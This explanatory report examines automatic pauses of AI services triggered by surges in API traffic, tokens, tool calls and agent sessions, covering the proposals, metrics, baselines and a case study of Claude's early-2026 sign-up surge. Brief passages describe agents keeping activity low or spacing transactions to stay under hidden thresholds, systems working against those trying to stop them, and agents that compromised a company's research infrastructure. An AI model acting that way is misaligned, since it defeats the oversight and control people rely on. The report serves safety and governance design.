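# Surges in AI Traffic and Agent Activity as Triggers for an Automatic Pause

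## What a volume trigger is and who has proposed one

A volume trigger is a rule that acts automatically when a count of AI activity, or its rate of change, crosses a set limit. Here, the action is an automatic pause, which halts or restricts AI services without a human decision at that moment. Companies that run AI models already count the work passing through their systems, for billing and to prevent overload, so they collect the kind of data such a rule would use. The argument for making the pause automatic is that some emergencies involving AI might unfold faster than people could notice them, confer and act. One objection is that AI activity also surges for ordinary reasons, such as the release of a popular product.

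An example makes the counts easier to see. Suppose an investment firm asks an agent for a report on a manufacturer's finances. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task in steps. The firm's software sends the instructions to a provider, a company that runs AI models for others. The model returns a plan and a first action, such as a search for the manufacturer's latest accounts. The software runs the search, sends back the results and receives the next action. This loop of planning, acting and observing separates an agent from a single prompt, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026).

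Each search, file change or payment that the agent makes outside the model is a tool call. API traffic consists of the requests the firm's software sends to the model and the text sent and returned. An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which one program uses another. Providers measure the text in tokens, which are often a word or part of one. The whole run, from instructions to finished report, is one agent session. In an invented example, the session takes thirty requests, each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record, and the software resends the whole record every time. The model then reads 930,000 tokens, and the provider could log the same report as one session, thirty requests or nearly a million tokens.

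Agents can also divide the work. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this task in which one agent assigns the search for news and filings to a second, the extraction of figures to a third and the analysis of trends to a fourth, then assembles the results. Exchanges between agents can also be counted, and the proposal closest to a volume trigger is based on them.

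### Three devices called circuit breakers

Writers on this subject seldom say "volume trigger". They say "circuit breaker", a term that already covers three different devices.

Programmers use the term "circuit breaker" for code that manages a program's calls to another service. When those calls keep failing, the code stops sending them for a while and immediately returns an error instead. Later it lets a test call through to check whether the service has recovered. This spares the program a long wait and the failing service a flood of repeated requests.

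The same term can mean a cap on what one customer or one agent may do. Reid and colleagues recommend hard limits on each agent's rate of actions, total resource use and frequency of tool calls, which they call agent-level circuit breakers. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of autonomous agents, gives default limits of 40 tool calls per agent per task and 120 messages per unit of a task, to stop agents from looping. Human adjudicators can change both. Such limits are fairly easy to defend because a single task has a natural size. An agent that has made 400 tool calls while booking one flight is probably stuck. A service with millions of users has no natural size, so nobody can scale the 40-call limit up to it.

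An emergency calls for pausing a whole service, or every service in a sector, which is what a volume trigger would do. Reid and colleagues' glossary puts agent-level rate limits and market-wide pauses under one entry, so a company said to have "circuit breakers" may only limit how many requests each customer can make per minute.

### The stock-market model

Proposals for AI borrow the emergency pause from stock exchanges. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a government page for investors, describes the US rules. Exchanges halt all trading when the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, falls far enough below the previous day's close. A fall of 7 or 13 percent stops trading for 15 minutes, but only if it happens before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20 percent at any time during the trading day stops trading until the next day. Trading in a single stock pauses for five minutes if its price reaches the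 edge of a band around its average over the preceding five minutes and does not move back within 15 seconds.

All of these limits are based on price rather than on the number of shares traded, which exchanges also count. A steep fall in price is close to the harm that the halts exist to contain, because investors have lost money and buyers may be running out. High trading volume doesn't reliably indicate harm, because volume rises on good news as well as in a panic.

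During the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when US share prices plunged and then largely recovered within minutes, a trader who wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500, used an automatic rule based on volume. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the trader's algorithm fed in orders at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders were meanwhile buying and selling nearly 140,000 contracts, over a third of all the volume, while typically keeping no more than a few thousand. The algorithm sold faster as volume rose, though longer-term buyers had arguably not yet absorbed what it had already sold. In a report quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, regulators warned that high volume is "not necessarily a reliable indicator of market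 liquidity", meaning the ease of finding someone to trade with.

Counts of AI requests or tokens are far more like trading volume than price. Stock exchanges halt trading when the S&P 500 falls far enough below the previous day's close, and that fall is itself a loss. AI has no comparable public figure, so a designer who copies the stock-market halt still has to find a signal to trigger it. AI traffic also grows from month to month and differs between a Monday morning and a Sunday night, so a volume trigger needs a baseline of the activity expected at a given time, allowing for growth and those cycles.

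### What the proposals contain

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind come closest to naming that signal. They worry that artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any task that people routinely do, might first appear in a network of agents none of which has that ability alone. They propose that agents do business inside a controlled market, with automatic circuit breakers that halt or slow them when measures of risk cross a threshold. The possible triggers they list include "rapid increases in inter-agent transaction frequency", one group of agents taking an abnormal share of resources, and the rate at which the network produces new tools. A separate passage on runaway growth in capability adds the rate at which an existing agent creates new ones. The response could range from slowing particular agents to pausing all non-essential activity, and full operation would resume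 only after analysts had classified the anomaly and, where necessary, contained it.

The paper gives no figure for a "rapid" increase, no period over which to measure it, and no estimate of how often a healthy market would trip the limit. It also doesn't define non-essential activity. Tomašev and colleagues want the trigger conditions hidden and changeable because advanced agents would probably learn to stay just below a fixed threshold, for example by spacing out their transactions. That is a good reason for an operator to keep a live threshold secret, but it doesn't excuse the lack of a method for choosing one. The operator would need a method anyway, and outsiders could examine it without learning the current setting.

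Tomašev and colleagues say their framework is for a future, large-scale network of agents. In the market they propose, every agent has a registered identity tied to a legal owner, and a tamper-resistant ledger could record what each agent does. A present-day provider has accounts and requests, and may be unable to tell whether a request came from a person, an ordinary program or another company's agent. It therefore cannot simply count transactions between agents.

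Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, considers emergencies in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly. Some cases are adversarial, meaning that a system works against the people trying to stop it. Others are accidental, as when many agents compete for energy or money too quickly for people to step in. Gruetzemacher reserves automatic breakers mainly for accidental cases, where breaking the links between systems should end the runaway process, after which people can investigate and restore service. For adversarial cases, Gruetzemacher prefers measures that officials authorise step by step and keep in force until they have verified that the danger is over. The exception is when loss of control has already damaged people's ability to respond. In such extreme circumstances, breakers with extreme thresholds might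 be useful in both kinds of case.

If Gruetzemacher is right, a volume trigger could catch some dangers but miss others. A cascade of agents reacting to one another would plausibly raise activity counts enough to be noticed, but a system hiding from its operators would have reason to keep its activity low. The paper does not pursue this point because detection and verification are outside its scope. It describes what should happen once "dynamics exceed safe operating parameters" but does not define those parameters for AI.

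The existing breakers that the paper uses as comparisons all rely on an agreed quantity with agreed safe limits, which AI breakers lack. Stock exchanges measure an index, electrical grids disconnect equipment when the frequency of the current strays, and nuclear reactors shut down when safety readings leave their permitted range. Gruetzemacher argues from these examples that AI breakers could be designed and deployed now with fairly little political difficulty. That seems plausible for the shutdown mechanism, but much less so for the rule that would trigger it. The paper is also inconsistent about scale. Its summary lists shutdowns across several countries among the breakers for the gravest class of accident, but the main text warns that breakers are generally a poor fit for that class because of the damage a false alarm (a crossing of the limit when there is no emergency) could do.

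Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute prepared their framework, dated August 10, 2026, for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Their main case for an emergency pause is a market in which many agents respond to the same signal at once. For example, an energy retailer trims its price, and a large population of shopping agents switches to it together. The retailer raises its price to cope with the rush, the agents all leave for the next cheapest retailer, and the cycle repeats. The framework proposes "population-scale monitoring with tiered circuit breakers", which would pause or slow activity when the monitoring detected such a pattern.

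Reid and colleagues propose a signal based only partly on volume. They suggest tracking how often agents switch between sellers and how closely their actions coincide. Timing matters because a thousand agents switching in the same second threaten the market, while a thousand switching at random over a day do not, even though the daily total is the same. The framework also includes circuit breakers that respond when agents' combined use of a shared resource passes a threshold, which is closer to a plain volume trigger. It too would keep the trigger conditions secret. It cites Tomašev and colleagues on circuit breakers, so the agreement between the two documents is weaker evidence than agreement between independent proposals would be.

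Reid and colleagues supply no thresholds either, and they call choosing limits "non-trivial" even for a single agent. They are more candid than the other authors about who would have to act. Where several organisations share a platform under common rules, the platform can monitor the agents. Agents on the open internet have no shared platform, so companies would have to coordinate a halt, and they have no forum for doing so. No standards body has brought the operators together, and it is unclear what legal protection a company would have if it stopped a service that others depend on.

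Writers who favour much stronger controls have not proposed a volume trigger either. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists emergency measures for governments, from tracing the hardware on which a rogue system runs to shutting down data centres. The list includes circuit breakers, but these would be built into the stock market, the power grid and supply chains to limit the damage that AI systems cause. The paper does not include a surge in AI activity among its triggers.

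### What operates today

As of December 2026, no provider, law or international agreement is publicly known to use a volume trigger for AI emergencies. Providers do not publish all their internal safeguards, so one could have such a rule without saying so.

Existing legal thresholds apply to training. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compares three regimes based on the computing power used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A US executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶, and a voluntary UK code is emerging around comparable levels. None of the three attaches obligations to inference, the running of a model after training, which is where API traffic and agent sessions arise. Ansari also rates twenty mechanisms for governing inference and finds that commercial technology for fifteen of them is already in use. Much of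 the technology for monitoring and restricting AI use is therefore available, at least where the provider cooperates.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced on July 23, would require developers of advanced systems to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or fully shut them down. The Office of Congressman Lieu, the bill's sponsor, describes a graduated response, from an initial slowdown to a full shutdown. According to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a catastrophic incident, so a person would have to give the order, and it would come after harm had already occurred.

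The closest thing to a volume trigger already in use comes from routine engineering. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), a study of production incidents, describes bursts of traffic that overwhelmed servers and caused errors and timeouts for users. Engineers responded by capping the tokens and requests waiting to be processed and by throttling individual clients. The caps fit the literal definition of a volume trigger, because the system restricts service automatically when a count crosses a limit. But their purpose is to keep the service running, and engineers can find a workable limit by observing the load at which the machines start to fail. The equivalent for an emergency trigger would be evidence of the level of activity at which danger begins, and none of the proposals offers any.

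## Choosing what to count

The designer of a volume trigger has to choose a quantity to measure before setting a limit. The main candidates are requests, tokens, sessions running, sessions started, tool calls, messages between agents and computing power. The choice hardly matters on an ordinary day. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) examined a week of records from GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. In a sample of 13.5 million agent sessions from June 2026, the counts of sessions, model requests, tool calls and tokens rose and fell together. Such counts stop moving together when a model changes or when people start using agents in a new way, and a badly chosen measure would then be misleading.

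### Requests and sessions

A provider's servers log each request on arrival, so the provider can count requests almost immediately. Customers get their own figures slightly later. Anthropic gives business customers one-minute totals that typically appear within five minutes, according to its *Usage and Cost API*. Providers' internal controls can react faster. Google Cloud warns that a spike lasting only seconds can lead to throttling, even when a customer's average for the minute is within the limit.

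Requests are quick to count but hard to interpret, because agents send most of them in coding work. In the Copilot records, agents continuing their own work made 87 percent of the requests. *CacheWise* (2026) also found that, among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, requests following a finished tool call were at the median 20 times as frequent as requests a user started. A rise in requests may mean that more people are working, or that the same number of agents are each taking more steps.

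Automatic retries can also push the number up, because an agent often tries again when a tool fails, and each attempt brings another model request. Liu and colleagues found long loops of failure and retry in 9 percent of turns (a turn is one user instruction and everything the agent does in response). Those turns typically took 36 requests, and the retrying used up to four times as much computing power. If a popular website or code library broke, thousands of agents could start retrying at once, and requests would surge even though no model was doing anything dangerous.

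The word "request" also needs a fixed meaning. Here it means a single call to the model, whereas *TraceLab* (2026), another study of coding agents, uses it for a whole task from the user, which may involve many calls. Copilot averaged 6.6 calls per turn, so the two definitions would give very different figures for the same work.

Sessions show more directly how many agents are at work, but the start and end of a session exist only in the agent's software. Microsoft controls that software for Copilot, so it can log sessions as they happen. A provider that receives requests from another company's agent has to work out which requests belong to the same session, for example from the account and the timing. Labels help only a little. According to OpenAI's *Usage*, a reference page for customers, the company's reports can mark traffic from its Agents API, but traffic without a known source goes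 under "unlabeled", which may include any number of other agents.

The number of running sessions includes many in which the agent is doing nothing. The median Copilot session lasted 4.2 minutes but the mean was 62.6, and in sessions with more than one turn, the agent typically spent 80 percent of the time waiting for the user. The number of new sessions jumps as soon as someone launches many agents, then falls back even if those agents run for days. Both numbers depend on whether an agent launched by another agent counts as a new session.

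Counting users would miss most agent activity. The technology news site The Decoder reported that about three people at OpenAI kept roughly 100 coding agents running, and that these agents made 7.6 million requests in 30 days.

### Tool calls

Because tool calls take effect outside the model, they are closer to possible harm than requests or tokens are. Who can count them depends on where the tool runs. OpenAI and Anthropic run some tools, such as web search, on their own servers and count those calls. However, Anthropic's usage reports leave out code execution, which appears only in daily cost figures. Anthropic also tells organisations which connectors (links to outside services) their staff use, but it describes this figure as a count of the people who have used each connector, which doesn't show how many actions the agents took. When a tool runs on a customer's computer, the provider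 can find the call in the text of the conversation, but the customer's software carries it out.

Most tool calls are harmless. In Copilot, 35 percent opened a file and 17 percent ran a command. A designer would therefore want to distinguish calls that change something from calls that only read.

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) used an AI model to sort 177,436 public tools into tools for perception, such as searching a database, reasoning, such as a calculator, and action, such as sending an email. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected the tools from the code-sharing site GitHub and from Smithery, a registry of agent tools. All of them were created between November 2024 and February 2026 and use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools through small programs called servers, each offering one or more tools.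 As a check, fourteen people each labelled 100 tools, and they agreed with the model 81 percent of the time.

Action tools rose from 27 to 65 percent of downloads over the 16 months. The number of servers able to make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Software development and other IT work accounted for 67 percent of the tools and 90 percent of server downloads. The study is therefore good evidence that developers increasingly equip agents to change things outside the model, but much weaker evidence of how often agents do so.

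The weakness is that the method uses downloads as a substitute for actual calls. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers. A download records an installation, after which an agent might call the tool a million times or never. The method also counts each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it, so someone who installs a browser package and only reads web pages still adds to the share for action.

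Stein acknowledges that the data exclude private tools and some common ways of installing public ones, and reveal little about the context in which agents use a tool. The name of a general-purpose tool also doesn't show what an agent is doing with it. An agent can use the same browser tool to read the news, book a flight or download malicious software. General-purpose tools grew from 41 to 50 percent of downloads. A trigger that counted calls to payment tools would miss a payment an agent made through a bank's website. Stein adds that monitoring public tools will stop being useful if agents build their own tools as they need them.

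### Tokens

Providers record how many tokens each request uses. These figures are precise and available as quickly as request counts, but the number of tokens used for a given amount of work varies enormously.

Much of the variation comes from the session record that an agent's software resends with each request. The provider can keep a processed copy of the repeated text, called a cache, and reuse it instead of processing the text again. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), a case study of one deployment, reports that a coding agent using a Claude model read 15.31 billion input tokens, 99.3 percent of them from the cache. In another period of the study, a different model, GLM, produced a comparable amount of code from 900 million input tokens, about a seventeenth as many. The Claude setup also produced four times as much output. OpenAI and Anthropic report cached and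 uncached input separately, so a designer can exclude the repeated text from the count.

Long inputs have a similar effect. A sample record in OpenAI's *How to use the Usage API and Cost API* averages 300 input tokens per request. The median Copilot request has 68,000 input tokens, more than 200 times as many. A few customers who start submitting whole code libraries or long legal files could raise the token total more than many new users asking short questions.

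Reasoning tokens are text that a model generates while working towards an answer, and users mostly do not see them. Some counts include them, but the Copilot records do not. When a count includes them, a new model can raise the total without any change in what people ask for. This is the main criticism in The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month*, which argues that Google's monthly total mostly reflects computing effort and is a poor measure of real use. The article cites an analysis in which Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model, used about 17 times as many tokens per request as its predecessor. Google does not break down the total, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its growth came from reasoning. The criticism still holds for a trigger, because replacing one default model with another could multiply tokens while requests stayed level.

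A model update can also change how much people use a service. Fortune (2026) reported that weekly users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, more than tripled with the release of a new model, while weekly tokens grew fivefold. Employers' incentives can also affect usage. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* reported that Uber encouraged its staff to use as many tokens as possible, a practice known as tokenmaxxing, and spent its annual AI budget in four months. Uber then introduced spending caps, which would have lowered the count.

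Customers submit batch jobs in bulk for later processing, so a large block of tokens can appear in the traffic hours after the request. OpenAI and Anthropic both label batch work, so this distortion is fairly easy to remove.

### Messages between agents and computing power

Tomašev and colleagues propose a trigger based on how often agents transact with one another. A platform that carries agents' messages can log them immediately, but when agents belonging to different companies communicate by email or through ordinary websites, no single company has the full count. Messages are the most direct evidence that agents are reacting to each other, but their number also depends on how programmers divide a task among agents. Four agents preparing a financial report exchange messages that a single agent doing the same job would not send.

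The software that assigns work to a data centre's chips records how much computing power is in use, and an operator can read that figure almost immediately. Unlike a count of customers' requests, it can include training and internal experiments. But companies try to keep expensive chips busy, so the total may stay level while the work changes completely. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in August the company restricted research on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent, but researchers moved other models onto the free chips, which made up for about 85 percent of the fall. The total for the workloads OpenAI analysed hardly changed. A surge in the use of one dangerous model could be hidden in the same way if it displaced other work, so a designer would need the figures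 for each model.

### One event in four measures

An example shows how much the measures can differ. Suppose a provider has 120,000 agent sessions running, with 2,000 starting and 2,000 ending each minute. Each session lasts an hour and involves 40 requests and 44 tool calls, roughly the Copilot averages. Each request produces 250 tokens of visible output, close to the Copilot median, and 750 tokens of reasoning, an invented figure.

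The provider then releases a model update that doubles the length of the reasoning and changes nothing else. Later, someone launches 10,000 extra agents within one minute, and they work at the average pace.

| Count per minute | Before | After the update | When the agents start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions started | 2,000 | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| Requests | 80,000 | 80,000 | 86,700 |
| Tool calls | 88,000 | 88,000 | 95,300 |
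| Tokens written | 80 million | 140 million | 152 million |

A trigger set at a 50 percent rise in tokens written would pause the service because of a routine update. The launch of 10,000 agents would then raise tokens written by only 8 percent from the new level. The number of sessions started would not change at the update and would rise sixfold at the launch, but only for a minute. An hourly count would show 130,000 sessions instead of 120,000, a rise of only 8 percent.

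The choice of which tokens to count matters too. If each request also reads 68,000 tokens of instructions and history, the update raises the total of tokens read and written by about 1 percent. An engineer who counts only the tokens written would get an alarm, while one who counts the total would not.

The result for requests depends heavily on how fast the new agents work. The Copilot average includes long waits for users. In the median turn, an agent made 4.5 requests in 63 seconds, and 10,000 agents working at that speed without a break would add about 43,000 requests a minute, an increase of more than half. Requests are therefore a better sign of agents running unattended than the table suggests. The calculation does not account for longer reasoning slowing each agent down.

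### Activity that provider counters omit

Counts of customers' API traffic leave out a company's own use of its models unless the company adds it. That use is large at OpenAI, which reported that by mid-August 2026 agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of activity for every workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI already measures most of its internal use, so a provider in its position could include that use in a trigger.

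A company has good reason to count its internal AI activity. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. A trigger that counted only customers' requests would probably have excluded those agents' activity.

Models that people run on their own machines are much harder to include. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and no provider then receives the requests. The GLM model in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* ran on the company's own equipment. If a customer switched from Claude to such a model, Anthropic's counts would fall just as if the customer had stopped work. An automatic pause might cause the same switch on a larger scale, and the provider's figures would then show a drop in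 activity that had only moved elsewhere. Adding up several companies' figures would not recover the missing activity and can count some activity twice.

### Matching the measure to the emergency

If the danger is a sudden mass launch of agents, whether by an attacker or by agents that create more agents, the best measure is the number of sessions started each minute. A provider that cannot identify sessions could count requests per account instead, though a customer with many accounts could spread the launch across them.

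For harmful actions on outside systems, such as a wave of automated bank withdrawals, counts of tool calls by type are more useful than any total. The bank may have a better count than the AI provider, because the bank records each withdrawal whether the agent used a payment tool or a browser. In a market where agents react to one another, the operator needs the exact times of messages and transactions, which only the operator is likely to have. For agents out of control inside an AI company, the most useful measure is the computing power used by each model and for each purpose, including internal use.

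Total tokens are not a good measure for any of these cases. Tokens written per request are still worth recording as a check on the other measures. If tokens per request jump while sessions, requests and tool calls stay level, the most likely cause is a model update, which gives the operator a reason not to pause the service.

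## What normal traffic looks like

Google's API traffic more than quadrupled between October 2025 and October 2026, so a volume trigger first has to allow for growth. Pichai (2025), the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, told investors that Google's own models were processing 7 billion tokens a minute for API customers. He reported over 10 billion in *Q4 earnings call* (2026), more than 16 billion in *Q1 2026 earnings call* and about 22 billion in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. Alphabet reported about 19 billion in an investor presentation between the last two calls. Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that the rate was nearly 32 billion by October 28.

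OpenAI's figures are similar in size. At its developer conference in October 2025, OpenAI (2025) said its API was processing 6 billion tokens a minute, 20 times the level of two years earlier, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bests Google in Race for Consumer AI Token Consumption*. OpenAI (2026) reported more than 15 billion at the end of March, eight months ago.

| Date | Google, tokens a minute | OpenAI, tokens a minute |
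|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 7 billion | 6 billion |
| Early 2026 | over 10 billion | |
| March 31, 2026 | | over 15 billion |
| Late April 2026 | over 16 billion | |
| Around May 2026 | about 19 billion | |
| July 22, 2026 | about 22 billion | |
| October 28, 2026 | nearly 32 billion | |

Google's growth is about 3 percent a week, or a doubling every five and a half months. The published figures are too rough for tuning an alarm. For example, Alphabet reports 40 percent growth in the latest quarter, but the rounded figures of 22 and 32 billion would give 45 percent. The API figures also leave out most of Google's AI activity. Around May 2026, Alphabet reported a total of 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across its products, which is about 73 billion a minute, nearly four times the API figure at the time.

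An alarm set in October 2025 at twice Google's API traffic would have had a threshold of 14 billion tokens a minute. Average traffic passed that level between the reports of early 2026 and late April, probably around the start of April if growth was steady, and every later figure is above it. By October 2026, even an hour with 45 percent of the average traffic would have set off the alarm, so it would have been sounding almost constantly. An alarm set at twice the early 2026 figure would have been useful only a few months longer, because traffic passed its threshold of 20 billion between May and July.

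### Building a baseline

Traffic figures published every few months hide short surges as well as daily and weekly cycles. If traffic ran at ten times its normal level for one hour, the quarterly average would rise by only 0.4 percent. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* is indirect evidence that the cycles matter. It offers, at a higher price, processing at a more consistent speed "even during peak demand", which suggests that busy periods slow the standard service. A provider can measure the cycles directly from its own minute-by-minute counts.

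The usual way to build a baseline is to split past traffic into a trend, a repeating cycle and whatever variation remains. An engineer first averages traffic over whole weeks, so that busy and quiet hours cancel out, and fits a growth rate to those averages. This gives the trend. The engineer then divides the traffic in each past hour by the trend at that time. If Tuesdays at 3 p.m. come out at about 1.4 week after week, then 1.4 is the factor for that hour. A week has 168 hours and therefore 168 factors. Taking the median of the past eight weeks is safer than taking the mean, because one old surge hardly moves a median. The expected traffic is then:

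expected traffic = trend × factor for that hour of the week

In an invented example, the trend is 16 billion tokens a minute, the Tuesday afternoon factor is 1.4 and the factor for 4 a.m. on Sunday is 0.6, so the provider should expect 22.4 billion on Tuesday afternoon and 9.6 billion early on Sunday. A reading of 20 billion would be 11 percent below normal on the Tuesday and more than double the normal level on the Sunday, but a single fixed limit would flag both readings or neither.

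The remaining variation is the scatter of actual traffic around the expected level, or baseline. It may be wider at night, when fewer customers are active and each one accounts for a larger share of traffic, so a reading 30 percent above the baseline could be alarming during the day and routine at night. Statistical alarm rules determine how far above the baseline to set the limit.

When traffic is growing, an average of the last four weeks underestimates current traffic because it reflects the level about two weeks ago. For Google's API, the expected level would be about 6 percent too low, which is tolerable. But OpenAI reported in March 2026 that use of Codex was growing by more than 70 percent a month, or about 13 percent a week. Codex's expected level would be more than 20 percent too low, so an alarm set 25 percent above that level would go off on an ordinary day. Each product's baseline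 needs to be projected forward to the present using that product's own growth trend.

The cycle can also drift. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, by May 2026 about a quarter of sampled individual users had given Codex at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours. An agent may finish such a task much sooner, but people can also leave the agent running overnight. If enough of them do, traffic in the quiet hours will rise, and factors learned a few months earlier will make a normal night look like a surge.

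The designer must also decide how quickly the baseline should adapt. A baseline that takes months to adapt will keep triggering false alarms long after a successful product launch has moved traffic to a new level. One that adapts within days will stop the false alarms sooner, but a slowly growing problem will also come to count as normal. Even a moderate setting has this weakness, because a population of rogue agents that doubled every five and a half months would be growing no faster than Google's customers.

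### Ordinary causes of surges

A single user can hardly change total traffic. OpenAI's heaviest token user uses about 100 billion tokens a month, according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026). That is about 2.3 million a minute, or 1/6,500 of the API traffic OpenAI reported in March. Large surges usually require many customers to change their behaviour at once, which they might do for several harmless reasons.

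Model launches can raise normal traffic. Google's total API traffic rose by about 43 percent between the reports before and after the launch of Gemini 3 Pro, and it stayed at the higher level, so the baseline had to rise too. Pichai told investors that Gemini 3 Pro has averaged three times as many daily tokens as Gemini 2.5 Pro since its release, but some of that work probably moved from older models, so the comparison overstates the effect on total traffic. A provider knows its own launch dates and can raise the limit in advance, but an attacker who also knows them could act on a launch day.

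**Viral features.** Queries to the Gemini app tripled between the second and third quarters of 2025, according to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. That is an average rise of about 9 percent a week. He called Nano Banana, Google's image generator, a "viral sensation", but did not say how much of the increase came from it. Past hits don't reliably predict how fast the next one will grow. Nano Banana 2 reached a billion images in nearly half the time its predecessor took, according to Pichai. After Google launched Omni, a video creation tool, in May 2026, the number of people making videos in the Gemini app each day rose by 40 percent within about two months.

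**News and public events.** Pichai said Google Search had its highest use ever during the 2026 World Cup, but he did not separate out the share from Search's AI features. Engineers can add a tournament to the baseline's calendar years ahead, but not a political row. A rival's failure can also bring in users without warning, which is a complication on days like September 3, 2026, when outages overlapped.

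**Price changes.** In mid-2026 OpenAI cut the price of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80 percent and another, Terra, by 20 percent, according to Webull's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Tops $40 Billion Ahead of $1 Trillion IPO Push*. The same spending could then buy five times as many tokens on Luna and 25 percent more on Terra. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, argues that cheaper AI makes more uses worthwhile and so increases consumption. This is plausible, but the piece doesn't measure the effect. Prices can also move traffic between AI providers. Webull reports that DoorDash and Airbnb had started using Chinese-made models to hold down their AI bills.

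**Scheduled jobs.** Programs often start work at a set time, such as midnight. According to Pichai's April 2026 remarks, 35 Google Cloud customers had each processed at least 10 trillion tokens in a year, or about 27 billion a day. Spread evenly, their work would make up about 4 percent of the API traffic of 16 billion tokens a minute. If all 35 ran the whole day's work in the same hour, traffic in that hour would roughly double. Real customers are far less synchronised, and a nightly peak would become part of the normal cycle anyway, although the jobs would arrive an hour early or late when the clocks changed for daylight saving.

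**Software faults.** Programs retry when the provider's own service fails, just as agents do when a tool fails. If each program retries a failed request up to three times, then during a complete failure the provider receives four requests for every piece of work and finishes none of it. OpenAI's *Rapidly scaling online storage to serve over 1 billion ChatGPT users* describes a storage platform that handles 22 million requests a second. The engineers' tasks included preventing it from overloading the systems behind it. Those requests are for stored data rather than for a model, but the danger of overload is the same.

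### The rush to Claude

In late February 2026 a political dispute sent a wave of new users to Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* that Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, demanded that Anthropic let the military use its models for "all lawful purposes", potentially including surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. If it refused, the Pentagon would end its contract and label the company a national security risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused. President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out the company's technology within six months, and Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

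Hours later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced an agreement to run OpenAI's models on the Pentagon's classified network. Altman said the agreement included the main safeguards Anthropic had asked for. Many ChatGPT users were unconvinced. They spread the message "Cancel ChatGPT" on Reddit and X, and some posted guides to moving to Claude.

Claude reached first place in Apple's App Store that weekend. By Monday, March 2, it had over 60 percent more free active users than at the start of the year, and daily sign-ups had quadrupled. Paid subscribers had more than doubled since October, according to Carrier Management. The dispute does not explain all of this growth. Claude had already climbed from 42nd place in the App Store to the top ten after Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, and had stayed there.

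Claude went down that Monday, with problems starting at about 5 a.m. New York time, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'*. Carrier Management puts the peak at around 6:40, when nearly 2,000 people had reported faults to the monitoring site Downdetector. Two hours later, complaints had fallen by two-thirds, but the Claude website and apps were still unavailable. Tom's Guide also mentions failures in coding tools. Businesses that used Claude in their own systems through the API were mostly or entirely unaffected.

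Demand may not have been the whole cause. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic blamed it, but in the statement that Carrier Management quotes, Anthropic thanks users for their patience "while experiencing unprecedented demand" without saying that demand caused the trouble. The trouble also began at 2 a.m. California time, when most Americans were presumably asleep, so it seems unlikely that American demand alone caused it.

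Whether a volume trigger would have gone off depends on what it counted. An alarm set at three times January's daily sign-ups would have gone off by March 2. An alarm on active users might not have, because their 60 percent rise over two months averages less than 6 percent a week, and a baseline that followed Claude's growth could have risen with it. But if much of the rise came in the last few days, as Anthropic's statement suggests, the count could have jumped well past any sensible limit. Outsiders cannot tell which happened, because the public figures are all percentages over weeks or months.

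A trigger that monitored only API traffic might not have fired, because the new users were mainly joining through the website and apps. The API stayed up, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it, since API traffic could also have surged without exceeding capacity.

If the trigger had covered the apps and paused every Claude service, it would have done more damage than the outage, because it would also have cut off businesses whose systems kept working. It would also have been a false alarm. Anyone at Anthropic could have explained the surge by looking at the news, but the rule would have used only the count, and someone creating fake accounts in bulk could also quadruple sign-ups.

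Restoring the service could have set off a second alarm, because traffic that returns from almost nothing to its usual level within minutes rises very fast. A trigger based on rate of change therefore needs to account for recent downtime, or it may pause the service again just as it recovers.

The effect would have continued after sign-ups slowed. Friar (2026) reports in *The Work Now Within Reach* that people on individual ChatGPT plans sent about 50 percent more messages a day six months after joining than in their first month. If Claude's new users behaved similarly, those who joined in March would still have been raising its baseline traffic in September.

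### How limited capacity distorts the count

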